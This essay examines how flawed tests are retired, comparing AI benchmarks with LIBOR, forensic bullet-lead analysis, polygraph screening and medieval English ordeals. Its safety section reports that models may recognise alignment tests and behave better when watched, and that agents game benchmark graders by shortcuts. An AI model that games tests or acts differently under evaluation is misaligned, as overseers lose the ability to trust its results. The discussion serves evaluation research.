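This lets evaluators get more use out of a nearly saturated test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. The gap grew faster than its margin of error, which rose from about 3 points to about 9 if we treat the two models' results as independent. Part of the gap came from refusals rather than reasoning or vision. Opus refused to answer 1.6 per cent of the time, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

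The stricter score combines consistent errors with intermittent ones. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever changed its answer between tries. It got roughly 11 of the 544 questions wrong almost every time, while usually solving close variants of them. Weaker models more often got the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. A user can catch an intermittent error by asking twice, but not a consistent one, because the model will repeat its wrong answer.

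A question that models always miss may be a bad question. To screen for this, Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 of their 315 question families because too few people could solve the first question, and another 115 after an audit for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar faults. The audit rejected nearly half of the families that had passed the human test, which gives some idea of how much work a clean benchmark takes. But people tried only the first question in each family. In one of the surviving families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they almost always solved the other three. The researchers had checked that variant by hand, but had not tested it on volunteers to confirm that people find it easy.

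We also don't know whether people would do better than 86 per cent. The volunteers, who worked without calculators or other aids, got 90.8 per cent of the first questions right. If someone had that chance of answering each of four questions correctly, independently of the others, they would get all four right only 68 per cent of the time. The models had to get all four right four times.

The questions are also harder for AI than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of a small group of models had got wrong. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam for a similar practice. If two models, A and B, can each solve half of a large pool of tasks, and the examiner keeps only those that A solves and B fails, A will score 100% and B zero. Humanity's First Exam largely avoids this unfairness, since 16 of the 18 models came out after its makers had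 finished collecting questions. But its results still don't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests.

Repeated testing doesn't correct for contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer will give it every time. Kelly and colleagues therefore keep 432 of the questions private. They used a Google model to mark the answers. This might have favoured Google's models, though OpenAI's took the top two places.

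### Repairing the old test

Repairing a benchmark can be cheaper than replacing it, and developers already know the test. But repair is especially difficult for benchmarks of AI agents, which use tools and take many steps to complete a task, because grading them means checking a changed file or a working program instead of a letter from A to D.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first covers task validity, which requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers outcome validity, which requires that an agent gets credit if and only if it has completed the task. The third covers how benchmark developers report results and disclose flaws they can't remove.

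Much of the checklist is ordinary good practice. Makers should keep the correct answers out of the agent's reach, freeze the test environment so that a redesigned website doesn't change the task, and run a reference solution to prove that each task is possible. They should also investigate odd results in trial runs. A seemingly easy task that agents fail may be impossible, and agents that pass only hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

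Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven in their marking, and all ten had weaknesses in their reporting. On a test of airline customer service, an agent that did nothing scored 38 per cent and beat one built on GPT-4o. On KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast low-level code, faulty checks inflated scores by 31 percentage points.

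They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and removed 33 percentage points of overestimation. That is a large improvement, but new scores can no longer be compared with old ones, so a thorough repair can remove the main reason for keeping a familiar test. In May 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited ten agent benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores without solving the tasks, and repairs only partly worked.

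Repairs also cannot make leaked questions secret again, and they tend to fix only the faults that the repairers were looking for. SWE-bench Verified was itself a repair, in which OpenAI removed many problems whose tests rejected correct solutions. Zhu and colleagues cite later research showing that some of the remaining tests accepted incorrect ones, enough to put 24 per cent of the top 50 leaderboard places in the wrong order.

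### Safety claims without an adequate test

A company buying a coding assistant can ignore the benchmarks and try several models on its own work. But a developer deciding whether a new model is dangerous has to rely on whatever tests exist, and there are no good tests for some dangers.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual.

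METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but cut nothing from it.

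A developer can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause a disaster or because it would not choose to. The second argument needs a test of the model's aims, and Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for testing them. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to pass the benchmarks.

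Passing a test may be only weak evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. An aligned model passes the test 95 per cent of the time, and a misaligned one, which often recognises the test, passes 80 per cent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8.6 per cent.

| Result | Chance that the model is misaligned |
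|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% |
| After a pass | 8.6% |
| After a fail | 31% |

Failing the test triples the estimated chance that a model is misaligned, but passing it offers little reassurance. If the test caught nine out of ten misaligned models, a pass would cut that chance to about 1 per cent.

The argument from limited ability avoids this difficulty, but it gets weaker as models improve, and tests hard enough to support it are running out. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant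 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Better access informs only the evaluators if they can't publish what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders have to take much of the reasoning behind both conclusions on trust.

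Developers should keep running weak alignment tests while they have nothing better, because a bad result is a useful warning. But they shouldn't treat a good result as permission to release a model. In the meantime, the case for release has to rest on other evidence, such as firm limits on what the model can do or safeguards that would work even if it were misaligned. If a developer can't provide that evidence, the lack of a better test is a reason to delay the release.

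## How were other discredited tests retired?

The English ordeals, battles and oaths all belonged to one legal system, so they are weak evidence for how long flawed AI benchmarks will last. This section adds three modern tests. Regulators took 16 years to get rid of LIBOR, an interest rate that banks could manipulate. The FBI stopped comparing the lead in bullets as soon as a scientific panel criticised how it used the results. US agencies still screen employees with the polygraph, more than 20 years after another panel judged it too inaccurate for that purpose.

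### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow without offering security. An administrator published it every business day for several currencies and lengths of loan. Lenders and traders used it to set payments on mortgages, company loans and derivatives. The Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) puts the value of the contracts that once referred to it at about $400 trillion.

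The banks on each LIBOR panel submitted estimates of their borrowing costs, not records of real loans. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. This stopped a single absurd figure from moving the rate much, but one bank could still shift the rate slightly. Suppose eight banks submit 3.00, 3.02, 3.04 per cent and so on up to 3.14. The middle four average 3.07. If the bank at 3.14 submits 3.00 instead, the middle four become 3.02, 3.04, 3.06 and 3.08, and the rate falls to 3.05. If that bank owes interest at LIBOR on £10 billion for three months, it saves £500,000.

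Banks also had a reason to understate their borrowing costs in a crisis, because a high figure made them look weak. The Wall Street Journal reported suspicions of this in April 2008, which is a reasonable date for when the rate was discredited. The scandal broke when the British regulator issued a formal notice against Barclays on 27 June 2012. An inquiry by the Treasury Committee (2012) followed within weeks. Banks eventually paid billions of dollars in fines for trying to manipulate the rate, as Jones (2017) reported in *Britain to scrap Libor rate benchmark from end-2021*.

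The government first tried to repair LIBOR. Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator, reviewed it and concluded in September 2012 that the system was broken but "not beyond repair", according to HM Treasury's *Independent review into LIBOR published*. His main proposals, listed in Clifford Chance's *The Wheatley Review on LIBOR* (2012), were a new administrator, regulation of the banks' submissions, an end to LIBOR in some currencies and loan lengths, and possibly a power to make banks take part.

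These reforms improved supervision, but banks still made few of the loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gave an extreme example in his July 2017 speech *The future of LIBOR*. For one currency and loan length, about a dozen banks had made only 15 transactions of a suitable size in all of 2016 (Bailey, 2017). The banks had submitted figures every business day, so on more than nine days in ten they had no new loan to base them on.

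Bailey stressed that he did not suspect further wrongdoing. Manipulation had discredited LIBOR, but it ended because it rested on judgement, a related flaw, since judgement makes a rate easier to manipulate.

When the FCA asked people why they still used LIBOR, the most common answers were that everyone else did, that the alternatives were less established, and that contracts using those alternatives were harder to trade. Two AI developers face the same problem if neither wants to drop an old benchmark alone. The FCA had also kept LIBOR going for years by persuading banks to continue submitting rates, because a sudden collapse would have left people holding contracts with no agreed way to work out what they owed.

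Bailey announced that after the end of 2021 the FCA would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit. He thought a firm date was essential, and cited the Swiss rate TOIS as an example. People had known for some time that TOIS would not survive, but serious work on replacing it began only after the Swiss agreed on an end date.

The substitutes were nearly ready. In April 2017 a British working group chose SONIA, a rate for overnight sterling loans. In June its American counterpart chose the rate now called SOFR, which is based on overnight loans secured on US government debt. Both rates are calculated from actual transactions, so no bank has to give an opinion.

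Most of the banks that Bailey's staff consulted thought the move would take four or five years, but it took longer for dollars. The panels for other currencies stopped at the end of 2021, while the dollar panel continued until the end of June 2023. Some people still held old contracts that they had not managed to rewrite, so the FCA required the administrator to publish a "synthetic" LIBOR for them. FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel* explains that the dollar version was a SOFR rate plus a fixed margin, and that the FCA prohibited new uses of it. According to the FCA, the last synthetic sterling rate appeared on 28 March 2024 and the last dollar rates on 30 September.

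### Comparative bullet-lead analysis

Police sometimes recover a bullet but no gun, or a bullet too damaged to show marks from the barrel. From the 1960s, the FBI offered a chemical comparison for such cases. In the later version of the test, examiners measured seven elements in the lead, including copper and arsenic. If the amounts in a crime-scene bullet and a suspect's bullet were close enough, an examiner would testify that the two probably came from the same source. Some told juries that the bullets probably came from the same box, according to Science News' *Forensics on Trial*.

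In 2002 the FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to assess the method. In *Forensic Analysis* (2004), the council approved of the chemistry but not of what examiners inferred from it. A single uniform batch of lead could make from 12,000 to 35 million small bullets, and one box of ammunition could contain bullets of up to 14 compositions. There was no public data on where manufacturers' ammunition was sold, so an examiner could not work out how many other people in a town might own matching bullets.

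The council recommended better statistics and more cautious testimony, and expected these changes to make the method more valuable. It did not tell the FBI to stop using the test, but the FBI suspended it when the report came out in February 2004 and ended it permanently on 1 September 2005.

FBI staff explained that decision in different ways. The FBI (2007) said the main reason was that neither scientists nor manufacturers could establish how much a match meant. In *Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies*, Marc LeBeau of the FBI Laboratory (2013) wrote that the laboratory had by then carried out all the council's recommendations and validated a new procedure. He said it gave up the test anyway, partly because the recommended statistical techniques conflicted and partly because the media were calling the test "junk science".

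A New Jersey appeals court had also recently reversed a murder conviction after rejecting the test, as Post (2005) reported in *FBI bullet test misses target*, and lawyers expected challenges in hundreds of other cases. "We cannot afford to be misleading to a jury," the laboratory's director told the head of the FBI in 2005, according to internal memos that The Washington Post later obtained and Wrongful Convictions Blog's *Forensic test full of holes* (2012) reproduces. In public, the FBI said it "still firmly supports the scientific foundation" of the test. It could abandon the method without admitting that the science was wrong, which probably made the decision easier.

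The FBI also gave up little by dropping the test. It had used the test in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, roughly 100 a year, and fewer than a fifth of those led to evidence at a trial. No other American laboratory offered the test by then (Cole and Thompson 2005, *Lawyers Should View Scientific Evidence With Critical Eye*), so the FBI's decision ended its use nationally.

The test could be considered discredited before the council's report. William Tobin, an FBI metallurgist, began to question it before he retired in 2000, and in 2002 he and Erik Randich, another metallurgist, published a detailed critique with colleagues. Counting from 2002 would add about two years to both retirement lags.

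Dropping the test did not correct the convictions it had helped produce. In 2005 the FBI wrote to about 300 laboratories and agencies, but two years later it acknowledged that its message might not have been clear enough or reached the right people. The FBI and the Justice Department then reviewed 232 transcripts of old testimony and judged the testimony inappropriate in 150 of them, or 65 per cent.

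### The polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner compares reactions to the important questions with reactions to others. Police use polygraphs to investigate particular crimes. Security agencies also use them to screen applicants or staff with general questions, such as whether they have ever revealed secrets.

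In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council concluded that the polygraph could detect lies about a specific event "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought screening was almost certainly less accurate, because its questions are vaguer and two people may understand them differently. It judged the accuracy of screening "insufficient to justify reliance on its use" in federal agencies.

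This is much worse because spies are rare. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies. If the polygraph catches 80 per cent of the spies but also fails 16 per cent of innocent people, it will flag eight spies and about 1,600 loyal employees. The agency could make the test easier to pass, so that only 0.4 per cent of innocent people fail. But if the easier test catches only 20 per cent of the spies, eight of the ten will pass and keep their jobs.

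The American Polygraph Association disputes the council's pessimism. It cites 80 research projects that it says found accuracy of 80 to 98 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Most of those projects concerned specific events rather than screening. Even if screening were 98 per cent accurate for both spies and innocent people, the agency in the example would still wrongly flag about 200 loyal employees to catch its ten spies.

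Agencies can also argue that the polygraph is useful even if it is inaccurate, because fear of it may deter spies or make people confess. The council accepted that this was possible but found no evidence that a real polygraph produced more confessions than a dummy machine the subject believed in. Leeson's theory of the ordeal also relies on people believing in the test.

One agency, the Department of Energy, did cut back its polygraph testing. The department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening about 800 people in 1999 after evidence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. Congress soon told it to test 13,000, although the energy secretary thought 800 were enough, and later extended the programme further. In October 2006, after the council's report, the department adopted new rules that reduced the number of people covered from more than 20,000 to between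 2,000 and 2,500. The Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing* quotes the department's explanation for refusing to abolish the tests, which was that abolition "cannot be reconciled" with Congress's direction to write a new polygraph policy.

Congress had been stricter with business. In 1988 it barred most private employers from using lie detectors but exempted the government.

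Other agencies expanded their use of the polygraph. In 2012 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, added a question about leaks to intelligence agencies' tests (POGO, *Intelligence Chief Uses Unreliable Lie Detector Technology to Plug Media Leaks*). In the spring of 2025 the FBI and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security were using polygraphs to look for leakers (Michigan Public, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025). The White House reportedly stopped the Pentagon's tests that July, after an adviser to the defence secretary complained that he might have to take one (Macias, *White House orders Hegseth to stop polygraphs on Pentagon staff*, 2025). Testing had resumed by early September 2026, by which time investigators had tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers (Loving, *Pentagon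 Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, 2026).

The Pentagon is revising its polygraph interviews. It had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from people's words, voices and faces, but *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that, according to officials, some of these tools were not part of the current revision. Agencies still use the polygraph to make decisions about employees, unlike trial by battle, which stayed lawful for centuries after people had stopped using it.

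Critics of an agency may rely on the polygraph too. In December 2025 three senior Democrats in Congress wrote to the homeland security secretary questioning whether the acting head of the government's cybersecurity agency was fit to lead it, and cited a failed polygraph among their reasons (Thompson, Himes and Swalwell 2025).

### What went with a fast end?

| | LIBOR | Bullet-lead analysis | Polygraph screening |
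|---|---|---|---|
| Discredit date | April 2008 | February 2004 at the latest | 2003 at the latest |
| End of working use | June 2023, when the last bank panel stopped | February 2004 | Still in use |
| Formal retirement | September 2024 | September 2005 | None |
| Lag to end of working use | 15 years 2 months | Less than a month | About 23 years so far |
| Lag to formal retirement | 16 years 5 months | 1 year 7 months | About 23 years so far |
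| What ended it | The FCA set a date after which it would not compel banks | The FBI stopped doing the test | Nothing yet |
| Single controlling user | No | Yes | No |
| Input that someone could withdraw | Yes, the banks' estimates | Yes, the FBI's laboratory work | Yes, but only by the agencies that want the test |
| Ready substitute | From about 2017 | No | No |
| Visible errors | Many | Few before 2005 | Few |

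Three chosen cases can suggest causes but are too few to establish them, especially with four possible factors to separate. The choice could also make retirement look slower than it usually is, because all three tests mattered enough to attract an official inquiry. If a laboratory or a bank quietly dropped a bad test after the first complaint, there may be no report of it.

Visible errors fit the pattern worst. The banks' manipulation of LIBOR was public knowledge, but the rate lasted 12 years after the Barclays notice. The FBI dropped its bullet test while saying it had found none of the test's results to be wrong. Polygraph errors are mostly hidden, because a loyal applicant whom an agency rejects rarely gets a chance to prove their loyalty. The council also found that agencies did not keep records in a form that would show how accurate the tests were. But agencies kept using the polygraph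 even after a notorious failure, when Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two tests while spying for Moscow.

A discredited test seems to need a substitute only when people can't manage without the answer it gives. A prosecutor without a bullet match can use other evidence or drop the case, so the FBI needed no replacement. A borrower with a variable-rate loan has to pay some rate, so LIBOR could not safely end until another rate was available. Agencies also have to decide whom to trust with secrets, and the council saw no alternative to the polygraph that would be ready soon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cross-Cutting Intelligence Issues, and More from CRS* describes how congressional researchers later asked whether automatic monitoring of employees' financial and criminal records could make polygraphs unnecessary.

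A test that depends on someone's input is easier to retire only if nobody forces or persuades them to keep supplying it. The English ordeals stopped after the Church withdrew its priests. Many of the banks that submitted rates for LIBOR would also have liked to stop, but the FCA kept them submitting because too many contracts depended on those rates.

The bullet test may have ended quickly because a single user controlled it, but such control can also keep a test in use. The director of national intelligence has authority over polygraph policy throughout the executive branch, and a 2014 directive issued under that authority regulated the tests rather than ending them. The FBI had a stronger reason to stop using the bullet test, because defence lawyers could challenge its evidence and an appeals court had just thrown out a conviction. People who fail a screening polygraph have had less success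 with legal challenges. In October 2006 a federal court rejected one from six applicants whom the FBI and the Secret Service had turned down after they failed.

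## Does the English record predict how long flawed benchmarks will last?

Trial by battle stayed lawful for more than six centuries after *Glanvill* criticised it, so it is tempting to expect flawed AI benchmarks to last a long time too. No author appears to have made this argument at length. The version here is a reconstruction, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. English courts kept modes of proof for centuries after people had good reason to distrust them.
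2. Gameable AI benchmarks resemble those modes of proof in the respects that made them last.
3. Flawed AI benchmarks will therefore stay in use long after people have good reason to distrust them.

### What an argument from analogy needs

Counting shared features is not enough to judge an analogy, though textbooks often advise that an analogy gets stronger as the two cases share more of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, which compares swans of the same colour with lines of the same length. If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third, and the same is true of lines and their lengths. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

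In 2010 the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two conditions that address this problem. First, in the known case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature we want to predict. Second, we must have reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two cases. For benchmarks, this means working out what made an English proof last, showing that the same cause is present in benchmarks, and checking that nothing about them prevents it from having the same effect.

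Mary Hesse, an earlier philosopher of science, required the connection to be causal. The encyclopedia calls this too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve other properties with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no cause linking those properties to the attraction, but they went together reliably. The English proofs ended in such different ways that they offer no reliable pattern, so an argument from them to benchmarks needs a causal connection.

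A feature that two cases share can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was probably a better place for life then because cold makes life harder.

Gaming may be a similar case. It is the most striking thing ordeals and benchmarks have in common, but Peter the Chanter cited the tricks he knew about as evidence against the ordeal. If gaming affected how long the ordeal lasted, it probably helped end the practice.

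Some analogies are meant only to show that an idea deserves investigation, but a forecast should also estimate how long something will last.

### Four years or 604?

Anyone who forecasts from past cases has to decide which cases to use, which is called the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many groups with different averages, and the data alone don't show which group is the right one.

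The English proofs are an extreme example of how widely survival times can vary. Counting from the council of 1215, trial by fire and water lasted four years, until the order of 1219, and trial by battle lasted 604, until the Act of 1819. Counting the same intervals from July 2025, when FutureHouse exposed wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, would put that benchmark's formal retirement in either 2029 or 2629.

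The starting date explains part of this gap. The council barred priests from the ordeals of fire and water but only reaffirmed older prohibitions on duels, so 1215 has no special importance for battle. Other ways of counting narrow the gap.

| Counting from | Counting to | Fire and water | Battle | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council of 1215 | Formal retirement | 4 years | 604 years | 151 |
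| Discredit date | Formal retirement | 27 years | 632 years | 23 |
| Discredit date | End of working use | 24 years | About 160 years | 7 |

Even the smallest ratio is too large for a useful forecast. Averaging the lags doesn't help either, because they vary too much. Parliament abolished wager of law 231 years after *Slade's Case*. Including it, the average lag to formal retirement is 297 years, and the lag for each of the three proofs differs from that average by more than 60 years.

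The two lags still differ widely if we measure them as shares of each test's life instead of in years, which might allow for AI moving faster than medieval law. The ordeals of fire and water lasted about 293 years, from Æthelstan's laws to 1219, and the last 27 of those, or 9 per cent, came after Peter's criticism. Trial by battle lasted 753 years from the Norman Conquest, and 84 per cent of that time came after *Glanvill*. For a benchmark that lasts five years, these shares give a retirement lag of either five and a half months or more than four years.

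Only the legal standing of battle and wager of law therefore lasted for centuries after the proofs were discredited. Fire and water would also qualify if we counted from Archbishop Agobard, who died 379 years before the order of 1219. But if we count from the first critic of ordeals in general, we should also count from the first critic of AI benchmarks in general, instead of from the audit of a particular test, and that would change the AI lags too.

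### Do benchmarks share the causes?

Trial by battle stayed lawful for so long partly because rights in English law did not lapse through disuse, and an unused right caused little trouble. Some of the bills in Parliament to abolish it also covered the appeal of murder, which had influential defenders.

Flawed benchmarks can last for some of the same reasons. An old set of questions costs almost nothing to leave on a website, and people may defend it to preserve something that depends on it, such as years of comparable scores. San Joaquin and colleagues also blame familiarity and "research inertia" for the continued use of benchmarks with bad answer keys.

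But no developer has a legal right to make customers or rivals accept a score on an old benchmark, such as one from 2019. Thornton could force the King's Bench to take battle seriously in 1818, although the judges disliked it. By Bartha's standard this difference is critical, because the rule about disuse was a large part of why it took an Act of Parliament to end battle.

The causes that kept the ordeals of fire and water in use apply even less well to benchmarks. Courts used those ordeals when they had no other proof, and the Church and local lords upheld them. AI developers usually have many alternatives. In 2025, eleven developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks. The lack of an alternative matters mainly for safety, where some dangers have no adequate test.

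The closest parallel to an old benchmark is trial by battle after about 1350, when battle was still available but hardly anyone used it. This supports a forecast that old benchmarks will remain available, but there was already little reason to doubt that.

### Developers are free to choose

Unlike judges, who had to apply the law, developers choose which scores to report. This should shorten the time a benchmark is used in product launches, and the change can happen within months. In July 2026 Pan and colleagues compared Cognition's new coding model with its rivals on FrontierCode 1.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a multilingual relative of SWE-bench. By 24 November, Cognition was using FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1, and had dropped the SWE-bench relative from its main table. The best Terminal-Bench score fell from 86.9 in the July table to 65.8 in the November one, even though a newer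 model achieved the November score. Cognition may have changed versions because the old one was getting too easy, whether or not it had flaws.

The same freedom lets a developer keep using a test that it knows is bad. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score to say that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote about three versions of SWE-bench. Both companies published the scores anyway. *Benchmarking is Broken* lists selective reporting among the practices that feed hype about AI.

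When developers can choose their benchmarks, they drop a test sooner once it no longer helps sell their models. This freedom does much less to remove a flawed test that still makes them look good.

### Outsiders can audit benchmarks

A medieval court could seldom find out whether an ordeal's result was right. Peter's best cases depended on luck, such as a supposed murder victim coming home. Anyone who can read a benchmark's questions can look for mistakes in them, and OpenAI says AI models have recently made this easier.

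AI auditors still miss flaws. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, the fault human engineers reported most often was tests that checked too little. They reported it for 9.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, while the review led by AI agents reported it for only 4.1 per cent.

Audits give critics stronger evidence sooner. That should shorten a flawed benchmark's total life, but it can make the retirement lag longer. Suppose developers drop a test 30 months after its release because the best models all score about the same. If critics expose its flaws after 24 months, the lag to the end of working use is six months. If they expose them after six months, the lag is 24 months, although developers have behaved the same way. Measured lags could therefore rise because critics expose flaws sooner, even if developers take no longer to drop tests.

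Outsiders also need enough information to act on an audit. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its overall findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro without giving its verdict on each task, so other developers can't delete the bad tasks and recalculate their scores. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including the results of checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner part of the test.

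Private benchmarks remove most of this difference between ordeals and AI tests. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 per cent on its Expert-SWE (Internal) benchmark, up from 68.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe how it built or checked the test. If the answer key is wrong, outsiders may never find out, so the test may never have a discredit date.

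### Benchmarks wear out

People could learn tricks for passing an ordeal, but repeated use did not in itself make the test easier. A public benchmark gets easier as its questions and solutions leak into training data. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that evaluators usually can't tell or control what data a model was trained on.

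Riddell, Ni and Cohan measured a related effect in 2024 on two older sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. According to Ganhotra, they found a gap of 32 to 62.5 per cent between models' performance on the problems most and least like their training data. Some of that gap may not come from memorisation, since common problems may also be easier.

Leaked answers raise scores, which at first makes a test's results more attractive to advertise, but later they make the test useless for comparing models. Suppose two models would score 60 and 70 per cent on a 500-question test without leaks, and both have memorised the same share of the answers.

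| Share memorised | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 3.3 |
| Half | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 2.1 |
| Nine tenths | 96% | 97% | 1 point | 0.9 |

The stronger model's lead in ability is the same in the last row as in the first, but the test can no longer measure it. A developer that was happy to advertise a score of 85 per cent has little reason to advertise 97 when its rivals have 96.

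Tests also stop being useful as models improve, even without leaks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts image tests such as MNIST and ImageNet, which drove progress for years, with today's benchmarks, which last for months. The paper treats a benchmark as already dead if the best model scores 80 per cent when the benchmark is released, and recommends a starting score between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Humanity's Last Exam started at 8 per cent, and Anthropic was still advertising a score on it almost two years later.

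*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) also uses 80 per cent as its threshold. Among the benchmarks in its sample on which no model had reached that score, 60 per cent came out in 2025 and 32 per cent in 2024. Only two dated from before 2023, and both test reasoning about more than text. Benchmarks evidently don't stay hard for long, but this doesn't show that people stop using them. Google's MMLU score was already above 80 per cent in 2023, and developers were still reporting MMLU scores in 2025.

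Wear therefore shortens headline use in the end, but a leaky test may have a profitable period before that.

### Benchmarks don't depend on belief

If Leeson is right, public criticism could make the ordeal less accurate by weakening people's belief in it. A benchmark's marking program gives the same code the same mark whether or not anyone trusts the benchmark. A discredited benchmark therefore stays as accurate as it was, and engineers can still use it to check whether a new version of a model has become worse. This makes continued use more likely, especially inside companies. Tests of a model's aims are a partial exception, because a model that recognises the test may behave differently.

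Religious belief also protected ordeals from criticism. When an innocent man failed, people could say that God was punishing him for another sin. Benchmark makers don't have that excuse when a test fails a correct answer. The Decoder describes a SWE-bench Pro task whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

This difference thus makes a flawed benchmark harder to defend in public but leaves it more useful in private.

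### No council can act for everyone

The Church could forbid every priest to bless the iron used in ordeals, whereas OpenAI could only recommend, in February 2026, that other developers stop reporting SWE-bench Verified. Without the power to forbid, the last use of a benchmark should come later, because it stays in use until the most reluctant developer stops reporting it.

Having a single authority matters less than it first seems. It makes a quick end possible, but the authority still needs a reason to act. The Church's ban on trial by ordeal took twenty years or more to work in Hungary, and Parliament had full power to abolish trial by battle for centuries before it did so.

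Developers can also switch benchmarks together without an authority to order it. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests that "a bit of coordination" may be all the field needs to make more use of realistic tests. Developers did something like this when they began moving from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) then added the newer test to its public dashboard. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS said it expected a clearer signal from the test's 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI later estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken.

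Nobody has measured how much any of these five differences affects how long a benchmark stays in use. Some shorten that time and others lengthen it, so nobody could say how far to adjust the figure, even knowing which English proof to start from. Some flawed benchmarks may last a long time, but the English record doesn't establish that they will.

### What carries over from England

Three narrower lessons survive, because AI benchmarks provide evidence for them too.

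People can stop relying on a test long before anyone abolishes it. English courts supervised almost no fights for centuries before 1819. Developers likewise drop most benchmarks without an announcement, and others may keep using a test after it disappears from product launches. Despite the warning label, Epoch AI still has a page for SWE-bench Verified, with results from the 484 problems that run reliably on its systems. Buyers may also keep using a score that developers no longer advertise. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

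A test also tends to end faster when it loses something it needs than when critics attack it. Scholars had argued against ordeals by fire and water for centuries, but English courts gave them up almost as soon as the priests withdrew. A benchmark needs to show measurable differences between the best models. Humanity's Last Exam still did, and it survived the exposure of its wrong answers. Vals AI archived SWE-bench Verified because it was saturated, not because of its bad tests.

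This parallel is loose because the Church deliberately withdrew its priests, whereas nobody decides to make a benchmark saturate. A regulator can also keep a test supplied for years after its suppliers want to stop, as happened with LIBOR. But the priests' withdrawal and benchmark saturation both matter because they leave a test unable to give an answer people can use.

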